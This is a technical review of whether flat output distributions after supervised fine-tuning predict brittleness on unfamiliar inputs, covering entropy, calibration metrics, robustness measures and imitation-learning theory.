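# Output confidence after supervised fine-tuning and the robustness of language models on unfamiliar inputs

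## The claim that flat output distributions signal brittle models

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first pretrain the network on a very large body of text to produce a base model. Most then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model further on example prompts paired with the answers they want. They use SFT to turn base models into chat assistants, teach them to write out their reasoning, and give them a character or a set of safety rules. Its effects beyond the training examples are much less clear. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), which compares several research areas that use SFT, describes SFT generalisation as "still not that well understood".

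The claim that flat output distributions signal brittle models is partly plausible and has some support, but it combines three claims that need quite different evidence. The first is that a model has not properly learned from SFT if it still spreads its probability thinly over many possible next tokens afterward. The second is that such a model will be brittle, meaning that it behaves unreliably on inputs unlike its training examples. The third is that more training would fix this.

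### From scores to probabilities

At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times its probability, and a token whose logit is 5 higher gets about 148 times. The full list of probabilities is the output distribution. It is flat if the probability is spread over many tokens and peaked if one or a few tokens have nearly all of it. Confidence here means only how peaked the distribution is, whether or not the answer is right.

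SFT adjusts the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) describes the standard method, in which the prompt serves as fixed context and the target at each position of the answer assigns probability 1 to the token in the demonstration. The loss at that position is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the model's probability for the demonstrated token. The loss is 0.69 when $p$ is 0.5, 0.11 when $p$ is 0.9, and 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99. The slope of the loss with respect to the demonstrated token's logit is $p - 1$, and for every other token it is that token's own probability. So each update pushes the demonstrated token's logit up and all the others down, including the logit of a synonym that would have worked just as well. This push weakens as $p$ approaches 1 but never reaches zero.

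If the data contained many different answers to the same prompt, a model would minimize its loss by spreading its probability over them in proportion to their frequency. But fine-tuning sets are small and often give one answer per prompt, so they do little to keep the distribution spread out. Developers also commonly train for several epochs, or full passes through the data. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked models over ten epochs and found that log-probabilities rose on most outputs, whether or not the outputs had improved.

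Instruction tuning can greatly increase a model's confidence in one answer. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) had models pick one of 30 integers, where an even spread would give each a probability of 0.033. The base version of OLMo-2-7B, an open model, came close to this, giving its most likely number a probability of 0.045. The base version of Google's gemma-3-4b gave the number 17 slightly less than an even share, but after instruction tuning it gave 17 a probability of 0.9996.

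There is no right answer to that prompt, so the tuned model's near-certainty about 17 cannot reflect better knowledge. Nor did tuning simply sharpen an existing preference. Another base model in the study already favoured 17, at 0.178, and its tuned version settled on 15 at 0.993. (Released instruction-tuned models have often had reinforcement learning as well, so SFT need not account for the whole jump.)

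The narrowing also appears in ordinary text. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) converts entropy, a measure of flatness, into an effective number of options per token, and reports that alignment tuning cuts this number by a factor of two to five overall. At the start of an answer, it can fall from 12 to 1.2.

### What counts as an unfamiliar input

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the fine-tuning data in some way that matters. They study many kinds of differences, and a result about one kind may not carry over to another.

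The simplest kind of unfamiliar input is a new topic. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned base models on about 20,000 worked mathematics problems and tested them on programming, graduate-level science, instruction following and resistance to harmful requests. Reasoning improved across several of these areas but safety got worse, so even "robust to new topics" is too broad a description of the training's effect.

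A harsher test keeps the topic and changes a rule. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) uses a card game in which jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 at test time. Its street-navigation task switches from absolute directions to relative ones. In the text-only version of the navigation task, per-step accuracy on the new rule fell from 80.8% to 1.3% after SFT and rose to 91.8% after reinforcement learning, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Much of SFT's reputation for brittleness comes from this study.

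Other studies keep the task the same and reword or misspell the prompt. Prompt wording may also explain why some models seem not to have learned a rule. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) traced much of the apparent memorisation to training data that used a single fixed prompt template. When the training data included varied prompts and written-out reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the two decision-making tasks in the study. This explanation does not rely on flat output distributions.

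The format can also change. For example, a model fine-tuned on chat turns may have to run as an agent that calls tools and sends emails, and its trained character may not carry over to that setting.

Some inputs are unfamiliar only relative to the fine-tuning data, because they require a skill that the model already had but the data left out. The paper *why does off model sft degrade capabilities* tested models on mathematics after fine-tuning them on chat answers written by a different model. Some of the tuned models did much worse on competition problems, although scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, mostly held up. Since these models had the skill before fine-tuning and lost some of it, it is doubtful that more training would help unless it includes that skill.

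### Three claims in one

The weakest version, the *input-level claim*, is that within a single model, the prompts that get flat outputs are the ones where the model fails once conditions change. A researcher can test this by recording the model's confidence on a set of prompts, altering the prompts, and checking which answers become wrong. Failures concentrated among the prompts with flat outputs would confirm the claim, while no relation or a reversed one would refute it.

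The claim has decent support for small changes to the input. Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, removed accents and apostrophes from French questions or added typing errors. They then sorted the questions each model had originally answered correctly by the gap in probability between its top two answers. In all six models, the quarter with the smallest gaps had the highest rate of answers turning wrong. Similarly, *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) found that, in a medical model that reads images and text, an answer that flipped under rewording had higher entropy than a stable one in about 82% of random pairings.

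If two candidates have nearly equal logits, a small disturbance is enough to swap their order, so a model with a narrow gap is almost by definition fragile under small edits. A changed rule or an agent setting can move logits much further, and then even a wide gap doesn't prevent a swap.

The relation between confidence and correctness can also reverse. In models trained with reinforcement learning, *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found a correlation of about +0.3 between the two. After SFT distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by another model, the correlation was about −0.5, probably because the model sometimes repeats itself until its token budget runs out and assigns high probability to every repeated token. The experiment concerns correctness in general rather than on unfamiliar inputs, but using confidence to predict which inputs a model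 will get wrong requires knowing whether the correlation is positive or negative.

The *model-level claim* is that models, or saved checkpoints of one model, are more brittle when their outputs are flatter. A fair test would fine-tune the same base model in several ways, then measure how flat each checkpoint's outputs are and how much accuracy it loses on OOD inputs. The checkpoints should be about equally accurate on familiar inputs, because a half-trained checkpoint that has flat outputs and does badly on everything could produce a correlation that isn't specific to robustness. The claim would be false if checkpoints with flat outputs lost no more accuracy than those with peaked outputs.

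Finally, the *causal claim* is that making a model more confident, by more training or otherwise, makes it more robust. Only an intervention that raises confidence can test this, and OOD performance must rise because of the added confidence. If performance doesn't improve, the claim fails for that way of raising confidence.

The causal claim is wrong in its broadest form. Dividing all logits by the same positive number, the temperature, makes the distribution flatter or more peaked without changing the order of the tokens. Suppose a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.9 on an easy question and 0.6 on a hard one, with a single rival answer in each case. Doubling the logits raises these to about 0.99 and 0.69. The model now looks more confident on both questions, but it gives the same answers, and its answer to the hard question would still be the first to change. Yu and colleagues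 rescaled logits this way on their French benchmark, choosing temperatures that brought the models' probabilities closer to their actual accuracy. Under the heavier edits, the average mismatch between the two fell from 24.2 to 5.6 percentage points for Gemma-3-4B-it, while accuracy stayed at 61.07%.

The input-level claim can hold even if the causal claim fails, because within one model, hard inputs produce both flat outputs and errors. Across models, overall confidence depends heavily on how developers tuned them, as the number-picking experiment shows, so a peaked model may be one whose tuning produces peaks on all inputs.

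*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) tested models on school mathematics problems, forcing them to begin their answers with each of the 20 most likely opening tokens. For the base version of Gemma4-31B, accuracy fell from 70.0% with the top-ranked token to 55.3% with the twentieth. The tuned version gave its top token a probability of 0.995, yet its accuracy was 96.7% with that token and 96.6% with the twentieth. Tuning made the model much more accurate, but its confidence in the first token no longer predicted success. A comparison of the two models would still suggest that confidence goes with quality.

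The claim that more training would fix the problem needs care, because extra epochs change much more than confidence. Ren and colleagues found that some failures on new topics after one epoch disappeared by the eighth. This is evidence for longer training in their setting, but it does not show that the sharper distribution caused the improvement. The model had also practised checking its own reasoning for longer, and that alone might explain the result.

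### Flat outputs and flat minima

The word "flat" can describe a model's output distribution over tokens or a minimum of its training loss. A minimum is flat if small changes to the network's weights barely raise the loss. Researchers usually measure this by sharpness, which *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) defines as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the loss's matrix of second derivatives. An old hypothesis, associated with Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's work in 1997, is that networks in flat minima do better on new data. That hypothesis is about how the loss changes with the weights, not about how the model distributes probability over tokens.

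Models with more peaked output distributions tend to sit in flatter minima of the loss. For a choice between two answers, the curvature of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit gap is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 at 99% confidence. *Flatness is a False Friend* (Granziol, 2020) extends the argument to networks with many layers, where the curvature shrinks along with the loss as weights grow and outputs approach certainty. A penalty on large weights, a standard guard against overfitting, should then give both sharper minima and better predictions. Granziol observed this in a simple classifier of handwritten digits, where the penalty raised validation accuracy from 93.5% to 94.1% and sharpness from 12.3 to 15.8.

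Qiao and Wang (2025), in *Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?*, proved that for a small network with a single input, some setting of the weights fits any training labels, even random ones, with near-total certainty and lies in an arbitrarily flat region of the loss. When the labels are random, such a network has memorised noise despite having peaked outputs and a flat minimum. The theorem does not describe language models, for which *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* cites recent evidence that sharper fine-tuned models do worse both in and out of distribution. But it does rule out using the association between flat minima and good generalisation to settle whether flat outputs signal robustness or brittleness.

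### Where the intuition comes from

The claim is appealing partly because a model that barely prefers its answer seems easy to push to a different one. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) provided early empirical support for this in *ProSA*. They gave three chat models commonsense questions, each worded in 12 different ways, and found that within every model, the questions with the steadiest results were also those with the highest confidence. They concluded that sensitivity to prompts essentially reflects confidence. That goes further than their data, because they averaged confidence over the same 12 wordings they used to measure steadiness, and they didn't change the models' confidence to test its effect. They also warn that comparing confidence between their models is not meaningful, so the result can't support the claim that models with flatter output distributions are more brittle.

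The suspicion also draws on SFT's poor record when rules change, and on Ren and colleagues' finding that under-training caused some of its poor results elsewhere. Since SFT lowers its loss by sharpening the output distribution, any remaining flatness looks like a sign of incomplete training.

The opposite intuition, that a peaked distribution is the warning sign, is about as plausible. The essay *instruction tuning and autoregressive distribution shift* argues that a pretrained model has learned to treat the text in its context as evidence about the world. When the model generates text, it treats its own fabrications as evidence too. Tuning it to write like an expert makes this worse, because experts seldom say that they were mistaken. On this account, a tuned model will be confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. The essay offers an argument rather than an experiment, but it shows how little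 we can conclude from the near-tie picture alone.

As of December 2026, no study appears to test the full claim by name. Since *ProSA*, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) has come closest to testing the input-level version. It examined whether low entropy on a normal prompt predicts that a model will resist misleading text. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the prediction scored from 0.49 to 0.81, depending on the model and the kind of misleading text. The models read images as well as text, and had gone through reinforcement learning rather than SFT alone.

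On the model-level version of the claim, *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) plots the output entropy of several SFT variants on familiar and unfamiliar tests. The entropy differences varied by model and did not cleanly separate the methods, and the paper treats the plots as a side analysis. The missing experiment would compare SFT checkpoints that differ in flatness but do equally well on familiar inputs, test which ones fail on unfamiliar inputs, and then train the flat ones further.

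## How confidence and robustness are measured

The missing experiment needs one number for how flat a model's output probabilities are and another for how badly the model does on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have several measures of each, and two measures of the same property can rank models differently.

### Confidence in the next token

The simplest measure is the top-token probability, $\max_i p_i$. It ignores how the model divides the rest of its probability. Entropy takes in the whole distribution:

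$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

If four options have probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the first contributes about 0.030 nats to the entropy and the others about 0.046 each, for a total of about 0.17 nats. Four equally likely options have an entropy of $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats, the maximum for four options. Papers that use base-2 logarithms report entropy in bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

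Neither top-token probability nor entropy directly measures how easily the model's choice could flip. Suppose one model gives its top three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, while another gives its top token 0.50 and spreads the rest evenly over fifty others. The top-token probability is the same, but the entropies are 0.74 and 2.65 nats. The second model's output is much flatter, yet its choice is much harder to flip because its top token leads the next by 3.9 logits, compared with 0.02 for the first model. The near-tie argument for the claim concerns this gap, so measuring entropy tests it only loosely.

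### Confidence in a whole answer

The probability of an answer $y$ with $T$ tokens, given a prompt $x$, is the product of its token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Long answers get low probabilities even when the model is sure of every word. If each token has a probability of 0.99, a 10-token answer gets 0.90 and a 100-token answer gets 0.37. Many studies therefore normalise for length by averaging the log-probabilities:

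$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Both answers in the example then score about −0.01. However, *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that this normalisation amounts to assuming that longer answers are no more uncertain than shorter ones, which is sometimes false. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that the correction can introduce its own bias. The normalised score is also no longer the probability that the model would produce the answer, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) notes.

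With or without the correction, a model that could phrase the same answer in several ways looks unsure. Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025), in *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, make the same point about tasks such as translation, where a low probability for the best answer may only mean that several answers are good. Semantic entropy tries to remove this effect. Kuhn and colleagues sample several answers, use a small language model to check which pairs imply each other, and put those into one group $c$. They add up the probabilities in each group and take the entropy over groups:

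$$SE(x) = -\sum_c p(c \mid x)\ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} p(y \mid x)$$

In one example, a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats when the three strings are counted separately and 0.33 nats when the two that mean Paris are combined.

A researcher can also ask the model how sure it is. The reply, usually a number or a phrase, is called verbalised confidence. This method works even when the developer doesn't expose token probabilities, but the reply is also generated text and may not match the distribution that produced the answer.

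### Calibration

None of these measures takes correctness into account. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. The usual test is expected calibration error (ECE). In the version in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), the researcher sorts $n$ answers into $M$ bins by confidence, then compares accuracy with average confidence in each bin $B_m$:

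$$ECE = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\,acc(B_m) - conf(B_m)\,\bigr|$$

Suppose a model answers five questions with a confidence of 0.9 and five with 0.6, and gets three right in each group. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE), their average, is 0.15. This model is overconfident. If it had answered the first group with a confidence of 0.7 and got all five right, it would have been underconfident with the same ECE. As *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) notes, ECE does not show the direction of the error.

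A low ECE doesn't mean that confidence helps to find the wrong answers. A predictor that always states its overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated, as *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated a predictor of this kind, which gave every answer a confidence of 0.5 and was right half the time. Its ECE was 0.00. Its AUROC, the probability that a random right answer gets more confidence than a random wrong one, was 0.50, which is no better than chance. The Brier score does penalise such a predictor. It averages the squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

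$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - o_i)^2$$

The constant predictor scored 0.25, where 0 is perfect.

Calibration and ranking also diverge in real models. Xia and colleagues tested whole-answer probability in 11 models. On SciQ, a set of science questions, its average ECE was 0.08 and its AUROC was 0.68. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, the ECE was far worse (0.39) but the AUROC was better (0.84). The input-level claim is about ranking, so AUROC is the natural way to test it. Forecasting a model's OOD accuracy from its average confidence requires the two to match, which is closer to calibration.

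### One name for different quantities

"Entropy" can refer to different quantities even within one piece of software. In TRL, a library for training language models, Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* logs the average entropy over the tokens that count toward the loss, which are normally those of the reference answers. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the library also supports GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains a model on text it has generated itself. For GRPO, Hugging Face lists entropy as an average over those generated answers.

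A model's entropy depends on whether it is measured on reference text or on the model's own output. On reference text, entropy may be high only because the model would have worded the text differently. Its own output is made of continuations it already considered likely. A model stuck repeating itself, as some are after SFT distillation, can have almost no entropy on its own output but high entropy on a reference solution to the same problem.

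Measured entropy also depends on the choice of inputs. A model that has memorised its training answers will have very low entropy on them, which shows little about its entropy on other inputs. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) averaged entropy over the tokens of 1,000 examples held out of training and found that it fell with more epochs. Those examples came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the average doesn't measure entropy on OOD inputs.

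Averaging entropy over an answer can also hide uncertainty about the one token that decides it. Suppose a model assigns 50% probability each to "yes" and "no" as its first token, then writes 99 more tokens with complete certainty. Its entropy is 0.69 nats at the first token and 0.007 nats on average. The model would appear undecided in a study that measured only first tokens, but nearly certain in one that used averages.

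Semantic entropy is not computed in a standard way either. Kuhn and colleagues group sampled answers by meaning and weight each group by the probabilities of its answers. Mudgal (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, counts how many of five samples fall in each group and reports the entropy in bits. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also uses probabilities but groups answers by the distance between their embeddings, which are numerical representations of the answers. A higher sampling temperature also affects the result because it produces more varied answers.

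### Measures of robustness

OOD accuracy, $A_{OOD}$, is the share of unfamiliar test items that the model gets right. It mixes robustness with general ability, so many researchers also report the gap to accuracy on familiar items:

$$\Delta = A_{ID} - A_{OOD}$$

The gap between accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar inputs can make a weaker model look more robust. A half-trained checkpoint that scores 40% on familiar items and 35% on unfamiliar ones has a gap of 5 points. A better checkpoint that scores 80% and 60% has a gap of 20 points, even though it is more accurate on both. If the half-trained checkpoint also has flatter output distributions, flat outputs will seem to go with robustness when it is measured by the gap, and with brittleness when it is measured by accuracy on unfamiliar inputs.

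Guessing makes accuracy harder to compare between tests with different numbers of answer options. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this on tasks with $K$ options by rescaling accuracy to $(A - 1/K)/(1 - 1/K)$, so that random guessing scores 0. An accuracy of 60% becomes 0.20 on yes-or-no questions and 0.47 on questions with four options.

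Prompt sensitivity is how much results vary across prompts that mean the same thing. If a model answers a question correctly under $k$ of $M$ wordings, the share of pairs of wordings that give different results is

$$\frac{k(M-k)}{M(M-1)/2}$$

One measure of robustness to rewording is the share of pairs of wordings in which the model gets one right and the other wrong. For a model that gets 9 of 12 wordings right, this share is 0.41. It is 0 whether the model gets all twelve right or all twelve wrong, so it means little without the model's accuracy.

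Researchers measure the loss of old skills, often called catastrophic forgetting, as the drop in accuracy from the base model to the tuned model on tasks that the fine-tuning data left out. The result depends on how the test collects answers. Kopiczko and colleagues used MMLU and compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options, without having it write anything. A model could keep its score on such a test while losing the ability to complete a long solution.

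Pass@N is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of $N$ sampled attempts. For a problem that it solves with probability $q$ each time, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-q)^N$$

Flat outputs can raise a model's pass@N, the share of problems it solves at least once in N attempts, without raising its average accuracy. A study that judges robustness by pass@N therefore gives some credit for flatness itself. For example, a model with flat outputs might solve each of two problems half the time, while a peaked one always solves the first and never the second. Both have an average accuracy of 50%, but over 16 attempts the flat model almost certainly solves both problems and the peaked one still solves only one. The gap between the two measures can be large in practice. One checkpoint in the study by Kopiczko and colleagues was right in 17.7% of its attempts on 30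 competition problems, but solved 46.7% of them at least once in 16 attempts.

### How far to trust the readings

SFT can change the relation between confidence and quality. *Confident in a Confidence Score* measured 12 confidence scores in six models before and after SFT on translation, question answering and school mathematics. What the study calls calibration is a test of ranking, the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). The researcher discards answers in order of rising confidence, plots the average quality of those that remain, and compares the area under this curve with the areas for random discarding and for an oracle that always discards the worst answer first:

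$$PRR = \frac{AUC_{conf} - AUC_{random}}{AUC_{oracle} - AUC_{random}}$$

This ratio got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of score, model and task, and better in 104. The change was statistically significant in 43 of the 112 and 47 of the 104. The paper concludes that SFT improves or worsens calibration unpredictably.

The even split may be partly an artefact. Some of the 12 scores rise with confidence, while others, such as entropy, fall. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the change for average token entropy was nearly equal and opposite to the change for average token probability (for example, −0.208 against +0.209 for the model BART on translation), as one would expect if the study had ranked answers by raw entropy without reversing its sign. Average token probability alone looks less erratic. It ranked answers better after SFT in 13 of the 18 combinations, including all six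 on question answering, and four of the five declines were in mathematics. Nearly all the significant changes also come from comparing the tuned model with the untuned one. Between the first epoch and the last, only two of the declines were significant.

The study's evidence on overconfidence does not have this problem. Log-probability rose from epoch to epoch for 51% to 68% of test outputs, depending on the model and task. When Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned on question answering, 51% of its test answers gained confidence while getting worse, and 12% lost confidence while getting better. In one case, a model correctly answered that lightning can strike the same place twice, with a confidence score of 0.39, but after SFT it gave the wrong answer with a score of 0.70. On some tasks, confidence was also slightly higher when an item resembled the training data, so it partly measures familiarity.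 That could support the input-level claim, since unfamiliar inputs would tend to get flatter outputs, but it would not show that the model fails on them.

Sometimes confidence hardly varies. Mudgal tested models with at most about a billion parameters on short questions and found an average token entropy below 0.01 bits in 32 of 35 combinations of model pair and dataset. Entropy was near zero whether the answers were right or wrong. When entropy is this low across inputs, no output distribution counts as flat, so the input-level claim cannot be applied to any of them. The evidence is narrow, because the 35 combinations cover only four small models, two of which appear more than once because the study paired them with several larger ones, and each combination had only 20 to 50 questions.

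In one example, a model chose option D with an entropy of 0.000 bits, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, which is a semantic entropy of 1.922 bits. Mudgal takes this to mean that a model can be confident in each token but uncertain about its answer. But if every token in a short answer has a probability above 0.999, as the paper reports, repeated sampling should produce the same answer nearly every time. Either the two measurements used different settings or one of them is wrong. Semantic entropy can also miss errors. Gemma3-1B gave consistent answers that were often incorrect, so its semantic entropy was close to zero too.

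Confidence can also be steady without being informative. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence under ten versions of an instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They scored steadiness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of a question's confidence across the versions. Whole-answer probability scored 0.94 on SciQ, and most other methods did as well or better. However, the score only covers versions that produced equivalent answers, so it omits the cases that matter for robustness, where rewording changed the answer. The methods did much worse at giving different confidence to answers with different meanings. Whole-answer probability scored 0.17 on a measure of how much more confidence differed between these answers than between equivalent ones, and a method that estimates confidence from the question alone scored 0.00.

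Asking a model how confident it is doesn't avoid these problems. Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with the probability of the chosen option in 30 models. Within a given model, task and prompt, the average correlation across questions was only 0.135. Stated confidence was less well calibrated in instruction-tuned models than in base models, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.287 against 0.191. Adding criticism, praise or irrelevant text to the prompt made models state higher confidence, which then tracked their internal probabilities less closely. A study showing that stated confidence predicts failure poorly therefore doesn't show that the output distribution does too.

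How answers are graded can also distort results. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found that ROUGE-L, which scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference, favours short answers, as does whole-answer probability. Long answers then look both unsure and wrong, so confidence seems to predict errors better than it does. Answer length alone was competitive with proper confidence measures under word-overlap grading, but came last when another language model judged correctness. In *UMAS* (2026), a study of systems made up of several models, length alone predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.66, which fell to 0.56 among answers of similar length.

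### What a sound test must hold fixed

Testing the model-level claim requires checkpoints from one base model, because pooling models with different training can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any one group. When Zhang and colleagues averaged confidence for each combination of model, task and prompt, stated and internal confidence correlated at 0.48. Among instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation was −0.005. Much of the overall trend arose because instruction-tuned models score higher than base models on both measures. Comparing flatness with robustness across released models could produce a misleading correlation for the same reason.

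The checkpoints should be about equally accurate on familiar inputs and be tested with the same prompts, sampling temperature, grader and maximum answer length. The length limit matters because a model that reaches it before giving its answer is marked wrong. Kopiczko and colleagues report the share of answers that end properly alongside accuracy, so readers can see how much of a difference in accuracy comes from answers being cut off. Researchers should measure entropy both on one fixed set of reference answers and on the models' own samples, separately for familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

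Testing the input-level claim requires fewer controls because it involves only one model, but answer length and question type still have to be comparable. Otherwise, confidence may only separate long answers from short ones, or mathematics from trivia.

Tests of the causal claim vary the amount of training, but "more training" can mean more weight updates, more passes over the same examples, or more different examples. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of updates at 51,200 and compared, for instance, one pass over 51,200 examples with 16 passes over 3,200. This separates repetition from the number of updates, but the model sees fewer different examples as repetition increases. Training longer on a fixed dataset keeps the examples the same, but increases the number of updates along with the repetition.

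Researchers can use temperature to control for confidence, because changing it doesn't change which token ranks first. They can lower the temperature of the checkpoint with the flatter output distribution until its average entropy matches that of the checkpoint with more training, and have both always pick their top token. Any advantage that the checkpoint with more training has on unfamiliar inputs must then come from something else that the extra training changed.

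## What theory predicts

There are two main arguments that flat output distributions make a model brittle. A near-tie between two tokens is easy to flip, and small chances of error add up over a long answer. Both arguments are sound under their own assumptions. But they support more training only if it improves the model's choices as well as its confidence, and there are several theoretical reasons to doubt that higher confidence always comes with better choices.

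### Near-ties flip easily

A model that decodes greedily always picks its most probable token. If the top two tokens have probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the difference between their logits, or margin, is

$$m = z_1 - z_2 = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

Suppose a change to the input shifts the leader's logit by $\delta_1$ and the runner-up's by $\delta_2$. The runner-up takes the lead only if $\delta_2 - \delta_1$ exceeds the margin $m$. The margin is 0.13 for probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, and 3.5 for probabilities of 0.95 and 0.03. An edit that raises the runner-up's logit by 0.5 relative to the leader's therefore flips the first choice but still leaves a margin of about 3.0 in the second.

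This is a good argument for the input-level claim, provided the edit moves the logits by similar amounts on every prompt. That is plausible for a typing error and fits what Yu and colleagues found for small edits. But some flips do no damage, because a near-tie between two synonyms flips as easily as one between a right and a wrong answer.

A wide margin can be harmful when a rule changes. In the card game from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, the face cards change value at test time, so the model has to change its answer to stay right. If it favours the old answer by a logit margin of 3.5, the new rule in the prompt must shift that margin by more than 3.5. The near-tie argument is about how stable an answer is, and stability makes a model robust only if the right answer stays the same.

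### Small error rates add up

If a model has a chance $e$ at each token of making an error it can't recover from, a 5,000-token answer avoids such errors with probability $(1-e)^{5000}$. This is about 0.7% for $e = 0.001$ and 61% for $e = 0.0001$. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces this argument to a 2023 post by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thought it showed that models that write one token at a time are doomed. The argument also lends some support to the model-level claim, since a model that puts slightly too much probability on bad tokens could do well on short answers and fail on long ones.

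How much flatness adds to $e$ depends on how the model picks its tokens. If it samples, all the probability on bad tokens adds to $e$, but lowering the temperature removes most of this risk without any training. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the ratio between any two probabilities, so a lone bad token with a probability of 0.001 drops to about one in a million. The chance of picking no bad token in 5,000 such steps rises from 0.7% to 99.5%. The remaining errors occur where the model ranks a bad token first. A lower temperature makes these errors more likely, and more training helps with them only if it changes the ranking.

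The formula also treats every token as equally risky. Arbuzov and colleagues instead propose two error rates:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{key})^{k}\,(1-e_{non})^{n-k}$$

Here $k$ of the $n$ tokens depend on distant context or outside knowledge, and the rest are rarely wrong. The paper cites a measurement that puts $k$ at about 9% of tokens in ordinary text, or 450 tokens in a 5,000-token answer. If each of those 450 has an error rate of 0.001 and the rest have no errors, the answer succeeds 64% of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that $k$ grows more slowly than the answer, which would end the exponential decay. But if $k$ stays at 9% of the answer, the decay is still exponential, though 11 times slower. They acknowledge that $k$ and the two error rates still need to be measured together on a single benchmark.

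How far an error spreads depends on how much of the later text relies on it. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) models this by assigning a strength to each position's dependence on each earlier position. According to the paper, errors in code stay local because most lines depend on their neighbours, while an early error in a poem can spoil the whole poem. This probably understates how far errors in code can spread, since one wrong function name can break a call hundreds of lines later. The formal difference between the two cases is also one of degree, because the bound for the local case still allows a constant loss per token, which compounds with length.

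Firmer results come from the theory of imitation learning, which studies how a learner can copy an expert from recordings of the expert's decisions. SFT is behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning. The recordings cover only situations the expert encountered. After a mistake, the learner may face a situation they don't cover, and so may be more likely to make another mistake. In this way, a model can create its own unfamiliar inputs even when the prompt is familiar.

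*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) starts from Ross and Bagnell's 2010 result that a learner's loss can grow with the square of the task's length. In a longer task, the learner has more chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can ruin more of the steps that follow. If the chance of a mistake at each token is $e = 0.0001$ and the model never recovers, a 5,000-token answer has on average about 1,070 ruined tokens, and a 10,000-token answer has about 3,680. If each mistake ruined only its own token, the averages would be 0.5 and 1.

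Foster and colleagues prove that this quadratic growth is avoidable. They analyse training with the logarithmic loss, which is the SFT loss, for an expert that always does the same thing in the same situation. The learner's task loss then grows at most linearly with length, even if the learner can't recover from mistakes. If the whole answer gets a single score, such as right or wrong, the bound does not grow with length at all. The proof works with whole answers instead of single tokens, because the SFT loss summed over an answer is the negative log-probability of that answer. A low loss therefore limits the chance of a mistake anywhere in the answer.

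The proof assumes that every step uses the same weights, as in a language model, and that the network can represent the expert exactly, which is less certain. For experts who vary their choices, as human writers do, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. The guarantee shows that long answers need not fail, but it covers only prompts from the same source as the training prompts, not unfamiliar ones.

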